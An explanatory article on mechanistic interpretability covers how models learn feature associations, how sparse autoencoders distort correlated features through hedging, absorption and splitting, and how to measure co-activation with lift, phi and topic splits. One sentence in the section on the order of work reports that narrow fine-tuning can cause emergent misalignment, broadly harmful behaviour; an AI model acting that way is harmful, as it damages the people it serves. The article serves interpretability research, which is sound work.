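# Learned Feature Correlations in AI Models and What They Show About a Model's Reasoning

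## What it means for a model to associate two concepts

A neural network learns internal representations of many concepts, such as a language, a landmark, or the mood of a sentence. An association between two concepts is a learned link through which the presence of one changes how the network represents or uses the other. Many associations are ordinary knowledge, such as the link between a country and its capital. Others come from accidental patterns in the training data, and people sometimes discover them only when the network makes a strange mistake. Researchers study these links in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how neural networks compute their outputs.

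In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) studied InceptionV1, an image classifier that had won a major recognition contest in 2014. They compared the internal patterns that favoured the label "grey whale" with those that favoured "great white shark". One pattern that looked out of place responded both to a shark's white teeth and pink inner mouth and to the red stitching on a baseball. So they pasted a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale. A small baseball changed the network's top label to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball".

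The team tried sets of ten such patches on 1,000 training images per class. The patches flipped about 2 in 5 images to the intended label, or about 1 in 2 when the team chose the best corner and size for each image. The team also pasted in patches of random noise to check that the effect did not come merely from covering up the original animal. They tested only one model, which is long obsolete, so these rates should not be applied to current systems. The case is worth remembering because people looked inside a network, saw a link they had not expected, and used it to predict an error.

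In the same work, InceptionV1 separated woks from frying pans partly by the food in them, and noodles counted in favour of "wok". Adding noodles to the corner of a picture made the network misclassify it 45% of the time, according to OpenAI's companion post, *Introducing activation atlases*. Carter and colleagues suspected that the training set had more pictures of noodles in woks than in frying pans. That explanation does not fit the baseball, since baseballs and sharks presumably almost never appear in the same photograph. They look alike in one small respect, and the network used one detector for both.

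### Activations, features and directions

As a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called an activation, with one number for each neuron. In a language model, each layer produces one list for every token (a word or a piece of a word). In InceptionV1, each layer produces one for every patch of the image, and the list can be 512 numbers long. Researchers also use "activation" to mean how strongly a single feature is present.

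A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own processing, that the model represents internally. Some neurons represent a single feature, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) remarks that this seems rare in large language models, where neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore usually treat a feature as a direction, meaning a particular mixture of neurons. The classic example comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen", as if gender had a direction.

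This assumption goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis. Written out, it treats an activation as a weighted sum:

activation ≈ z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_M a_M

Each *a* is the direction of one feature, and each *z* is how strongly that feature is present. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) adds the condition that at most K of the *z* values are nonzero for any one input. It compares the directions to the words in a dictionary, a few of which should be enough to describe any situation.

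*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak one, that some are. The strong version already has counterexamples. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and one kind of recurrent network stores a token's position in concentric layers. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls a strong form of the claim "almost certainly false" for transformers, the architecture behind most language models, but accepts that directions approximate some features well over a useful range. No counterexample can refute the weak version, because it claims only that some features are directions.

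Lee and colleagues' remedy is to limit each claim to one feature, in one model, at one layer, on one dataset. A network trained on Othello game records shows why the choice of feature matters. When researchers tried to read from its activations whether a square held a black or a white piece, they got 62–75% accuracy. When they tried to read whether the piece was "mine" or "yours", accuracy rose to 99%. The activations encoded the information linearly, but in terms the researchers had not tried first.

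A model can store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. This works because most features are absent from most inputs, so they rarely disrupt each other. However, the features' directions cannot all be at right angles, so one active feature looks like slight activity in others, an effect called interference. Cosine similarity is the usual measure of how closely two directions align, and it runs from −1 (opposite) through 0 (at right angles) to 1 (the same).

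### Reading features and changing them

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from a model's activations. The Othello results came from probes. Probes are limited because the researcher has to decide in advance what to look for.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns, without such a list, to express each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It is trained to reproduce the original activation accurately while using few dictionary entries. Each learned unit is called a latent rather than a feature because it may not match a feature of the model. L0 is the average number of latents the SAE uses per token.

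Latents come without names, and *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what sparse autoencoders are good for, describes the basic way to name them. A researcher gives a language model some texts on which the latent is strongly active and some on which it is weak, and asks what concept the strongly activating texts share. To check the label, the researcher has a language model mark which texts in a batch contain that concept, then measures how well the marks agree with the latent's values.

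Researchers intervene on a feature to test whether the model uses it, since reading the feature does not establish this. Ablation removes the feature's direction from the activations to see what changes, while steering adds the direction, either to see what changes or to alter behaviour. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes the best-known example, a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responded to the bridge in many languages and in images, and it activated most strongly only when the bridge was present. Those observations show what triggers the feature, but the causal evidence came when researchers forced it to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form. The model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

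### Four meanings of "correlated features"

When people call two features correlated, they may have any of these relations in mind:

- **Co-occurrence in the data.** The two properties appear in the same training examples more often than chance predicts. Anyone with the dataset can count this without opening the model.
- **Co-activation.** The two features are active on the same token or passage more often than chance predicts. This is a fact about the trained model, on some chosen set of inputs.
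- **Overlap in direction.** The cosine similarity of the two directions differs from zero. This is a fact about geometry and holds even while both features are inactive.
- **Causal influence.** Changing one feature changes the other, or changes what the model does with it. Only an intervention can establish this.

The four often occur together, so it is easy to measure one and report another. But some can also occur without the others, and the clearest demonstrations of this come from networks small enough for researchers to know the true features.

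Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks on artificial features. When they made a set of features always switch on together, the network placed them at right angles (a cosine similarity near 0) if it had enough dimensions. Features they prevented from switching on together tended to overlap, often pointing in opposite directions. Anyone who took overlap as a sign of co-occurrence would have been wrong in both cases. When the network had very few dimensions, it merged a co-occurring pair into a single direction, leaving no separate features whose co-activation could be measured.

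The results are more complicated with more realistic data. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to compress records of which words, out of 10,000, occur together in passages of text. Words that co-occurred often received overlapping directions, which helped the network reconstruct the records. For example, the presence of "December" contributed to reconstructing "Christmas". In a simpler test, they gave a network 12 features with a fixed, circular pattern of correlation and varied only its number of dimensions. With fewer than 6 dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle that matched the pattern in the data. With 6 to 10, it arranged them in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. As the number of dimensions approached 12, the features' directions separated to right angles. The overlap between two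 features therefore depends on how many dimensions the model has as well as on how often the features occur together.

These are toy networks, so the geometry of a large language model can't be inferred directly from them. But they do show that it is unsafe to infer why two features overlap from the overlap alone. According to *Spectral Superposition* (2026), features may share space either because they rarely or never occur together or because the data relates them. Extraction methods that return a list of separate directions lose this information.

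Features can also be active together without each having a causal influence on the output. Suppose the same words trigger two features, but later layers use only one of them. Both will be active on every relevant passage, yet ablating the unused one will change nothing. Lee and colleagues make the general point when they distinguish forming a representation from using it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) similarly distinguishes a feature that is present in the sum from one that the next layer can read off accurately. In the baseball case, there was causal influence without co-occurrence. The stitching changed the network's output about a whale even though the training photographs presumably gave no basis for connecting baseballs with sea animals.

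Some associations that a model learns have no simple linear structure. According to research that Lee and colleagues review, language models learn both countries' capitals and companies' chief executives, yet a single linear map can match countries to their capitals but not companies to their chief executives. The difference correlates with how often the pairs appear together in the training data. A search limited to linear structure would miss the association between companies and their chief executives.

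### Why a list of labels falls short

The case for studying associations, and not only features, rests on a short argument.

1. A reader learns from a feature's label what triggers the feature, and does not learn what the model connects with it.
2. Those connections affect the conclusions that the model reaches.
3. To explain a piece of reasoning, one has to account for what affected its conclusion.

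Therefore a list of the active features and their labels, however complete, does not explain the model's reasoning.

Premise 1 follows from how researchers label a latent, by comparing the texts that activate it with the texts that don't. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) argues that a full description should cover both what causes a component to activate and what happens afterwards. Even the description of causes can be wrong. The paper cites work on BERT, an older language model, in which annotators gave strikingly different meanings to the same direction depending on which dataset the example texts came from. The premise would matter less if a latent's triggers reliably predicted its effects. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is some evidence that they do, since steering it produced the effect its label suggests. Finding many latents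 whose effects under steering differ from their labels would be evidence against this.

The whale and wok examples directly support Premise 2. OpenAI reports that some hand-designed attacks on overloaded detectors succeeded up to 93% of the time. But this evidence comes from one image model, and the researchers picked the comparisons by hand. The test for language models is to ablate or steer one member of an associated pair and see whether the answer changes. If most co-activating pairs fail that test, the premise holds only for a minority of links, and researchers will need to find which ones. Most of the empirical disagreement is likely to be about this premise.

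Premise 3 can be partly tested, even though it looks like a matter of definition. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal. One could therefore give some people only the labels and others the labels plus the measured associations, then compare their predictions on new inputs. If the labels alone did as well, the argument would lose most of its practical importance. Sharkey and colleagues leave the question open. They say that treating a model as a "bag of features" leaves the arrangement of those features unexplained, but that the approach may be workable if only relations between near neighbours matter. Beckmann and Queloz give a philosophical reason to doubt that a list of features is enough. On their account, a model that represents Michael Jordan and also represents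 basketball players has two concepts, and the fact that Jordan is a basketball player lies in the link between them. A reader who saw only the two concepts on a list couldn't tell whether the model had learned that fact.

### Accurate, spurious and unexpected associations

Some associations reflect relationships that exist in the world as well as in the training data. A model that didn't associate Paris with France or December with Christmas would be a worse model.

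Other associations are artefacts of the data. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them, since photographs of fish often include fingers. This is a spurious correlation, which holds in the training data only because of how people produced the data and fails elsewhere. The link between noodles and woks is a harder case. Cooks really do put noodles in woks, but the presence of noodles is still a poor way to decide what kind of pan is in the picture. Even an accurate association can mislead a model that uses it to answer a question the association cannot settle.

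The third group is associations that humans would not expect. An unexpected link may or may not be sound, so this group overlaps with the other two. A small network that learned modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock) used a Fourier transform, a method that decomposes signals into waves. Researchers worked this out only afterwards, and the method was correct. Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature for transit infrastructure that responds to trains, ferries and bridges, and also to wormholes, a link that seems odd at first but is defensible. The link to fishermen's fingers was also unexpected, but it was an artefact. Surprise alone is therefore no reason to remove an association, but it is a reason to examine it more closely, because nobody will have written a test for a link they had not thought of.

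### The order of work

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps: break the system into parts, describe what each part does, and validate the descriptions. Studying associations requires a longer sequence. Researchers first extract the features, because a sparse autoencoder that splits one feature in two or absorbs one into another will create or hide associations in every later step. They then measure separately which features co-occur, which co-activate and which overlap. Finally, they use ablation and steering to test which of these links change the model's output.

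Interpretation comes after testing, because an explanation of a model's reasoning based on untested co-activations may rely on links the model never uses. The last step is to find out where in training an association came from and whether more training will spread it. This is especially important for fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Fine-tuning on a narrow dataset can lead to emergent misalignment, which is harmful behaviour across a broad range of topics that the dataset didn't cover.

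## Extracting features without distorting their correlations

Researchers measure associations between the features they have extracted, so an extraction error can look like a fact about the model. If a sparse autoencoder blends a little of one feature into the latent for another, the latents' directions will overlap even if the features' directions in the model are at right angles. If a latent stays off whenever a related latent is on, two features that always occur together will seem never to occur together. Both errors are common, and both can lower the autoencoder's training loss.

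### The training objective

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation *x*, computes a list of latent values *z*, and rebuilds the activation from them:

z = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder, W_enc, determines when each latent fires, meaning when its value is above zero. The decoder, W_dec, holds one direction per latent and determines what the latent adds to the reconstruction x̂. The two *b* terms are constant offsets called biases, and σ is a function that sets most of the values to zero. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, write the training loss as:

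loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λₛLₛ + λₚLₚ

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. Lₛ penalises firing many latents, Lₚ revives latents that have stopped firing, and the λ values set how much each penalty counts. Some designs control sparsity without a penalty. TopK keeps only the *k* largest latent values on each token, and BatchTopK does the same across a batch of tokens, so *k* is an average and can be a fraction. JumpReLU sets a value to zero if it falls below a threshold learned for that latent. In every design, the researcher chooses an L0, either directly or through λₛ.

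No term in this loss measures whether the latents match the model's features. The method assumes that a sparse dictionary that reconstructs well is also correct, but this can fail. Suppose a model has two features, f₁ and f₂, at right angles to each other, each with strength 1 when active. Only f₁ is active on 40% of tokens, both are active on another 40%, and neither is active on the remaining 20%. The autoencoder has two latents, but at most one can fire on each token.

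If the first latent points exactly along f₁, it reconstructs the f₁-only tokens perfectly but misses f₂ entirely on the joint tokens, so the average error is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. If that latent instead mixes f₁ and f₂ in proportions of 0.6 to 0.4, the error on f₁-only tokens rises from 0 to 0.308, but the error on joint tokens falls from 1 to 0.077, and the average drops to 0.154. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso keep the second latent fixed along f₂ in this calculation. If the second latent could move too, it could point midway between f₁ and f₂ while the first stayed on f₁. The error would then be zero, even though the dictionary would have no latent for f₂.

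They also prove a more general result for a simplified autoencoder with no biases and the same weights in its encoder and decoder. If latent *i* sometimes fires while feature *j* is active but displaced by stronger features, tilting latent *i* slightly towards feature *j* always lowers the expected error. The rate is 2 × P × E[mᵢmⱼ], where P is the probability of that situation and the *m* values are the two features' strengths. The correct dictionary is therefore not a local minimum, and training will move away from it.

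### What a low L0 does to correlated features

To see which features get mixed, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a toy model with five features at right angles in a 20-dimensional space. Each feature was active 40% of the time, so the true L0 was 2. Feature 0 had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another. An autoencoder with an L0 of 2 recovered all five features. They then started another autoencoder at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for features 1 to 4 each picked up a positive component of feature 0 but no component of each other's features. When the correlations were negative instead, these latents picked up a negative component of feature 0.

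Mixing grew with the strength of the correlation and with the gap between the chosen L0 and the true one. Below an L0 of 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the features. Uncorrelated features did not mix in the experiments, but the proof as derived gives some mixing even between them, because feature strengths are positive. For the same reason, the proof gives only positive mixing, so the evidence for negative mixing comes from the experiments. The trained autoencoders had biases, which can absorb a feature's average contribution, and this may explain why their results differ from the proof.

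Negative mixing could be the more widespread problem, because most pairs of topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative component of Harry Potter. Negative mixing also makes two unrelated latents look slightly similar when neither of their features tends to occur with the same third feature. If the latents contain amounts γᵢ and γⱼ of that third feature and are otherwise at right angles, their cosine similarity is γᵢγⱼ, which is +0.09 when both amounts are −0.3.

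A larger toy model had 50 features, random correlations and a true L0 of 11. When the autoencoder's L0 was also 11, it learned every feature. At 18 it still learned many of them correctly, but an L0 of 5 affected every latent, especially those for the most frequent features. On 100,000 samples, the incorrect dictionary learned at an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the true dictionary, limited to the same L0, had an error of 4.88.

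This undermines a standard way of comparing autoencoders, which is to plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the design with the lower curve. In the toy model, this method would have led researchers to reject the correct dictionary when L0 was below its true value. Training with too low an L0 also causes errors that are hard to correct later. When the team started at an L0 of 2 and gradually raised it to 11, many latents stayed wrong, whereas starting at 20 and lowering it to 11 gave the correct features.

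### Choosing L0 without knowing the true features

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore look for a symptom of mixing. If many latents contain pieces of the same features, their directions should be more similar to each other, so the team averages the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of latents:

c_dec = [2 / (h(h − 1))] × Σ |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)|, summed over all pairs i < j

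Here *h* is the number of latents and dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent *i*. In the 50-feature model, c_dec was lowest at the true L0.

They also trained dictionaries of 32,768 latents on real activations from two small open models, Google's Gemma-2-2b and Meta's Llama-3.2-1b, at a range of L0 values. They measured quality separately with over 100 sparse probing tasks, in which a probe can use only a few latents. On Llama, c_dec had a clear minimum. On layer 5 of Gemma-2-2b, it changed little over a wide range of L0, so its exact minimum meant little. But in both models c_dec rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and probing performance peaked just above that point. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, the minimum was around 200 for BatchTopK and 250–300 for JumpReLU. One L0 may not suit every latent, since at an L0 of 750 some latents seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed.

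The justification for c_dec assumes that the true features are at right angles, but the toy networks of Prieto and colleagues gave overlapping directions to words that occur together. If a language model does the same, some of the similarity that c_dec counts as a fault is a real property of the model. It seems safer to use c_dec to rule out an L0 that is clearly too low than to pick the exact value. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give similar advice, but because the curves are often flat near the minimum.

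They also claim that most commonly used autoencoders have too low an L0. Most of those they could check on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring autoencoders, had an L0 below 100, but the standard for "too low" comes from a few layers of two small models. But *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) tested latents for the first letter of a word in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public set of autoencoders for Gemma 2, and found the cleanest ones at an L0 of about 25–50 in the earlier layers and 50–100 in the later ones. The paper warns against treating these figures as optimal because results varied by letter, and its test covers only one kind of feature. The best L0 is also lower for narrower dictionaries. An L0 of 50 on a wide dictionary is therefore a reason for suspicion, but not yet proof of a fault.

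### Hedging, splitting and absorption

A correct L0 does not prevent distortion if the dictionary has too few latents. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) reports that when only one of two correlated features has a latent, training blends some of the other feature into that latent. This blending, called hedging, occurs because reconstructing both features imperfectly gives a lower squared error than reconstructing only one perfectly. In a toy case with one latent and two features, where the second feature occurred only alongside the first, the latent's cosine similarity with the second feature was about a quarter of its similarity with the first. A stronger sparsity penalty did not help, because the blending did not make the latent fire more often.

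To find hedging in a real dictionary, the team added one latent to an autoencoder of 8,192 latents for Gemma-2-2b and continued training. The new latent responded to CSS stylesheets in web pages. The existing latent that lost the largest component in the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link stylesheets. Until then, the "rel" latent had partly represented CSS. Anyone measuring its correlations would have picked up some of those belonging to CSS, and could not have measured CSS separately.

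Feature splitting occurs when a concept that has one latent in a small dictionary has several in a larger one. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found a Gemma Scope dictionary with one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with an uppercase "L". Each is easy to interpret, and splitting may even be useful if case matters to the question. But splitting divides the concept's co-activations between two latents, so a link that is strong for "starts with L" as a whole may fall below a threshold for each latent. The two latents also never fire on the same token, so they could be mistaken for competing concepts.

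Absorption is worse for this purpose because it can reverse the sign of a correlation. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues examined a latent that seemed to detect tokens starting with "S". It didn't fire on "short", although the model could spell the word and a probe could read its first letter. A latent for variants of "short" fired instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" probe as the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much along the probe's direction. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the letter, but ablating what remained after removing the probe's direction had no significant effect. The "short" latent had therefore absorbed the information about the first letter.

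Absorption lowers the loss because one latent fires where two would otherwise be needed. It requires a hierarchy, meaning that the specific feature never occurs without the general one. In the paper's toy model, a general feature was active on 25% of inputs and a specific one on 5%, always together with the general one. These rates imply a correlation of about +0.40 between the features. After absorption, the general latent fires only when the specific feature is absent, and the correlation between the two latents is about −0.11. The cosine similarity of their directions rises from 0 to about 0.7 because the specific latent now has to represent both features. A researcher would therefore find two latents that have similar directions and never fire together, although the underlying features are orthogonal and positively correlated.

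No width avoids both problems. Hedging gets worse as dictionaries get narrower, and Chanin and colleagues found it at every width they tried, from 128 to 65,536 latents. Absorption gets worse as dictionaries get wider and sparser. Matryoshka autoencoders reduce absorption by training nested dictionaries, each of which has to reconstruct the activation alone, but the inner dictionaries are narrow, which causes hedging. In Gemma-2-2b, weighting each inner dictionary at about 0.75 of the next larger one reduced both distortions without removing either, and gave better scores on most measures than the standard Matryoshka design or an ordinary autoencoder.

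### How stable a set of active latents is

Even when each latent looks sensible, the set that fires on a word may depend heavily on the wording around it. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, compared the latents active on a noun in sentences such as "This is a shovel" with those active on the same noun after one or more adjectives, as in "yellow shovel". Across 200 such sequences, typically 20–60% of the original latents switched off, even though a yellow shovel is still a shovel. The loss grew with the number of adjectives and often with layer depth. The trend was broadly similar in models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

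Co-activation falls more than these percentages suggest. If a noun loses 40% of its latents, and each drops out independently, only 36% of the pairs that fired together on the bare noun will still do so. A table of co-activations compiled from short, plain prompts may therefore provide little information about the same concepts in ordinary prose.

Nobody has fully explained the losses. Bolik and colleagues argue that interference alone is unlikely to account for their size. Absorption does not seem to be the main cause either, since Matryoshka autoencoders showed much the same pattern. In middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had been active in an earlier layer, so the model may already have used the information. On the noun itself, around 80% of these had dropped to near their firing threshold and were not strongly suppressed. The model may also represent a shovel differently after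 reading "yellow", in which case the losses reflect a real change in the model. The experiment tested only adjectives, so it does not show whether paraphrases have the same effect.

Training a dictionary again on the same text can also give different latents, because training starts from random values determined by a number called the seed. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) attribute part of the difficulty to the fact that the same activations can often be written as more than one sparse sum. Their training method adjusts each latent's bias to control how often it fires, and they prove that it recovers the true features if the data follow their statistical model. The proof does not establish whether a language model's activations meet that condition.

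*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) estimated how likely each latent was to reappear under a new seed. The stable latents carried most of the information that mattered for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. The unstable ones mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text, but they were not simply noise. Groups of them covered the same few dimensions in every run, though each run divided that space differently. An association between two unstable latents may therefore be an accident of the seed, even though the space they share is a reproducible property of the model.

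*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that stability rose during training with *k* at 64 or 128 but stayed near zero throughout with *k* at 256, which fits poorly with the advice to raise L0 to about 200. Dictionaries trained from different seeds can agree and still be wrong, since every run might mix the same correlated features in the same way, but if they disagree about a particular latent, at most one of them can be right. The paper also predicted stability from a single run with an AUROC of 0.869, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a researcher can screen for fragile latents without training several dictionaries.

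### Directions from contrasting examples

A researcher who already knows which concept to study can do without a dictionary. The simplest method is to collect one set of texts that have the property and another that lack it, average the activations over each, and subtract:

v = (mean activation over set A) − (mean activation over set B)

This difference-of-means direction has no L0 or width to choose, and there are no other latents that could split or absorb the concept. Like a probe, however, it cannot reveal a feature that nobody thought to look for.

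If an activation is a weighted sum of features, subtracting set B's average activation from set A's gives a direction in which each feature is weighted by the difference between its average strengths in the two sets. Features with the same average strength in both sets cancel out, and all others remain, whether or not the researcher noticed them.

Suppose a researcher uses film and restaurant reviews to find a direction for positive sentiment. If 80% of the positive reviews are about films but only 30% of the negative ones are, the resulting direction will contain half as much "film" as sentiment. Assuming the two features are at right angles and equally strong, its cosine similarity with the true sentiment direction is about 0.89, so the error could easily go unnoticed. If the researcher then builds a formality direction from reviews with the same imbalance, the sentiment and formality directions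 will have a cosine similarity of 0.2 because of the choice of reviews, even if the model represents the two concepts entirely separately.

The remedy is to match the two sets on everything except the property of interest, ideally by writing pairs of texts that differ in nothing else. Random sampling helps only when the sets are large. If each set has 20 reviews drawn from a pool that is half about films, the proportions of film reviews in the two sets will typically differ by about 0.16 by chance. With 500 reviews in each set, they will typically differ by about 0.03. Matching cannot separate some properties in natural text. For example, every occurrence of "short" starts with "S", so no choice of ordinary examples will isolate the word from its first letter.

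An autoencoder also picks up correlations from its data, but they come from the whole training corpus, and a researcher can do little about them afterwards. Correlations picked up from contrasting examples come from a few hundred texts that the researcher chose and can replace. For a known concept, this is a strong argument for using contrasting examples. Results for probes, which also learn from labelled examples, support the same conclusion. In the first-letter tests of Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, no Gemma Scope autoencoder matched a linear probe. However, if the test texts have the same imbalance as the training texts, a contaminated direction will score well because of the contamination, so a high score does not prove that a direction is clean.

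### Checks before trusting a dictionary

Good reconstruction is not one of these checks, because a sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations well while missing most of the features. On synthetic data with known features, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found that three of four leading designs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations but recovered only 7–9% of the features. The following tests are more informative, and a researcher should apply them to the particular latents whose association is in question and to the whole dictionary.

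1. Train the dictionary at several L0 values, from high to low, and plot c_dec and sparse probing scores for each. If the chosen L0 lies where c_dec is climbing steeply and probing is getting worse, the latents are probably mixing correlated features.

2. Add some latents (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso used 64) and continue training, alongside an unextended copy trained on the same tokens. If the old directions differ between the two versions along the new latents by more than they differ along random directions, the original dictionary was hedging.

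3. Compare each important latent with a probe for the same concept. Failure is a group of inputs that the probe classifies correctly and on which the latent does not fire. If ablating one more specific latent on those inputs removes the concept, that latent has absorbed it.

4. Let a classifier use two latents for the concept instead of one. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues counted a jump of more than 0.03 in the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, as a sign of splitting. The researcher should then combine the parts before counting co-activations.

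5. Retrain with a different seed and match the latents between runs. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) counts a latent as reproduced if some latent in the other run has a cosine similarity above 0.7 with it, and has a stricter version in which encoder and decoder must both agree. An association fails if either member has no match, or if both have matches and the link between them has gone.

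6. Repeat the analysis on a dictionary that is partly random. Korznikov and colleagues fixed either the directions or the firing patterns at random values, and these baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. If the random version yields about as many plausible associations, the plausible ones from the real dictionary are not evidence of anything.

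7. Reword the inputs, for example by adding adjectives that leave the concept intact. A pair that co-activates only in one phrasing may still be real, but the researcher should report it as a fact about that phrasing.

8. Run the same training set-up on artificial data with known correlations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, provide such data, with correlation, hierarchy and superposition built in. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same data to test the benchmarks themselves, and includes autoencoders with random weights, one with shuffled decoder directions and one that is perfect by construction. Failure here means that the recovered correlations differ from the planted ones in size or sign, or that the score being used cannot tell the perfect autoencoder from the damaged ones.

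## Measuring which features go together

A researcher with a reliable dictionary of features can measure how closely two features are associated by counting how often they activate together in a body of text or by calculating the cosine similarity of their directions. The two measures can give opposite results for the same pair, and either can produce links that mean very little.

### The unit and the threshold

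To count co-activations, a researcher has to choose a unit of text and decide when a feature counts as active in it. Suppose one feature fires on the word "patient" and another on "dosage". They never fire on the same token, but often fire in the same sentence and fire together in most medical documents. All three results are correct, but token counts reflect what the model represents at one position, sentence counts reflect ideas that occur in the same statement, and document counts mostly reflect topics.

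Longer units of text also limit how much one feature's presence can raise the probability of another's. A feature that is active in a random 1% of sentences will appear in about 63% of documents that are 100 sentences long. A second feature that guaranteed its presence would raise that probability by a factor of only 1.6, compared with 100 for single sentences.

The simplest threshold for counting a latent as present is zero, but it counts weak and strong activations equally. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve, 2026) uses a stricter rule. It takes each latent's highest value on any token in a sentence and counts the latent as present if that value exceeds a threshold based on the latent's own scores across the corpus. A paragraph or chapter contains the latent if any of its sentences does. This rule doesn't rank latents against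 each other as a TopK autoencoder does, which can make two latents seem mutually exclusive merely because only one ranked in the top K.

Thresholds based on a latent's own scores also have a drawback, because they hide how common its concept is. If a researcher sets every threshold at the 95th percentile, every latent will count as present in 5% of sentences. The count is worth repeating with a few thresholds and units, to find and report any association that depends on the choice.

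### Lift, conditional probability and phi

Suppose that, of *N* units, feature A is active in n_A, feature B in n_B, and both in n_AB. Three statistics describe the pair:

lift = N × n_AB / (n_A × n_B)

P(B given A) = n_AB / n_A

phi = (N × n_AB − n_A × n_B) / √[n_A × n_B × (N − n_A) × (N − n_B)]

In a hypothetical sample of 10,000 sentences, feature A is active in 500, feature B in 400, and both in 125. If the features were independent, the expected number of sentences with both active would be 500 × 400 / 10,000 = 20. The lift is 125 / 20 = 6.25, so the features occur together about six times as often as expected by chance. B is active in 25% of the sentences where A is active, compared with 4% of all sentences. Phi, the ordinary correlation coefficient for two yes-or-no variables, is about 0.25.

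Lift is easy to understand but unreliable for rare features. If two features each fire once in a sample of 10,000 sentences, and both fire in the same sentence, their lift is 10,000. Such coincidences are common in a large dictionary. A dictionary of 65,536 latents has about 2.1 billion pairs, so a test with a one-in-a-million false positive rate would still pass about 2,100 unrelated pairs. Requiring a minimum joint count helps, as does repeating the measurement on separate text. That text should come from different documents, because a single long article could supply most of the sentences where both features fire.

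Conditional probability has a direction, unlike the other two statistics. Here B is active in 25% of the sentences where A is active, while A is active in 31% of the sentences where B is active. This makes it a natural fit for hierarchies, where "spaniel" should imply "dog" but "dog" need not imply "spaniel". It has to be compared with the base rate, because a latent that fires on 80% of all inputs will also fire on about 80% of the inputs that activate any unrelated latent.

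Phi takes base rates into account and is less easily inflated by rare pairs, but it can reach 1 only when both features are equally common. In the earlier absorption example, the specific feature never occurred without the general one, yet their correlation was only 0.40 because the general feature was five times as common. Negative values are even more restricted, so two features that never occur together can have a phi near zero. If A and B in the example above never occurred together, phi would be only −0.05, even though 20 joint sentences would be expected by chance and a count of zero would be extremely unlikely.

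### Splitting by topic

A phi of 0.25 might look like evidence that the model connects A with B. But suppose that 1,000 of the sentences come from medical texts, and count again:

| Sentences | Total | A active | B active | Both active | Expected by chance | Lift | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 500 | 400 | 125 | 20 | 6.25 | 0.25 |
| Medical | 1,000 | 400 | 310 | 124 | 124 | 1 | 0 |
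| Other | 9,000 | 100 | 90 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Within each topic the correlation is zero. B is active in 31% of medical sentences and 1% of the others, whether or not A is active. The two expected counts add up to 125, exactly the number observed, so A and B go together only because both are common in medical writing.

The same method works with any number of topics. The researcher calculates n_A × n_B / N within each topic, adds the results, and compares the total with the observed joint count. If the observed count is still much higher, the topics don't fully explain why the features occur together.

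The topic labels should come from outside the model, for example from the source of each document. If the researcher defines topics by clustering the same latents, A and B help determine each sentence's topic, so splitting by topic can remove a real association or create a false one. A broad label such as "medical" may also cover both cardiology and dentistry, so an association that remains after the first split may disappear after a finer one.

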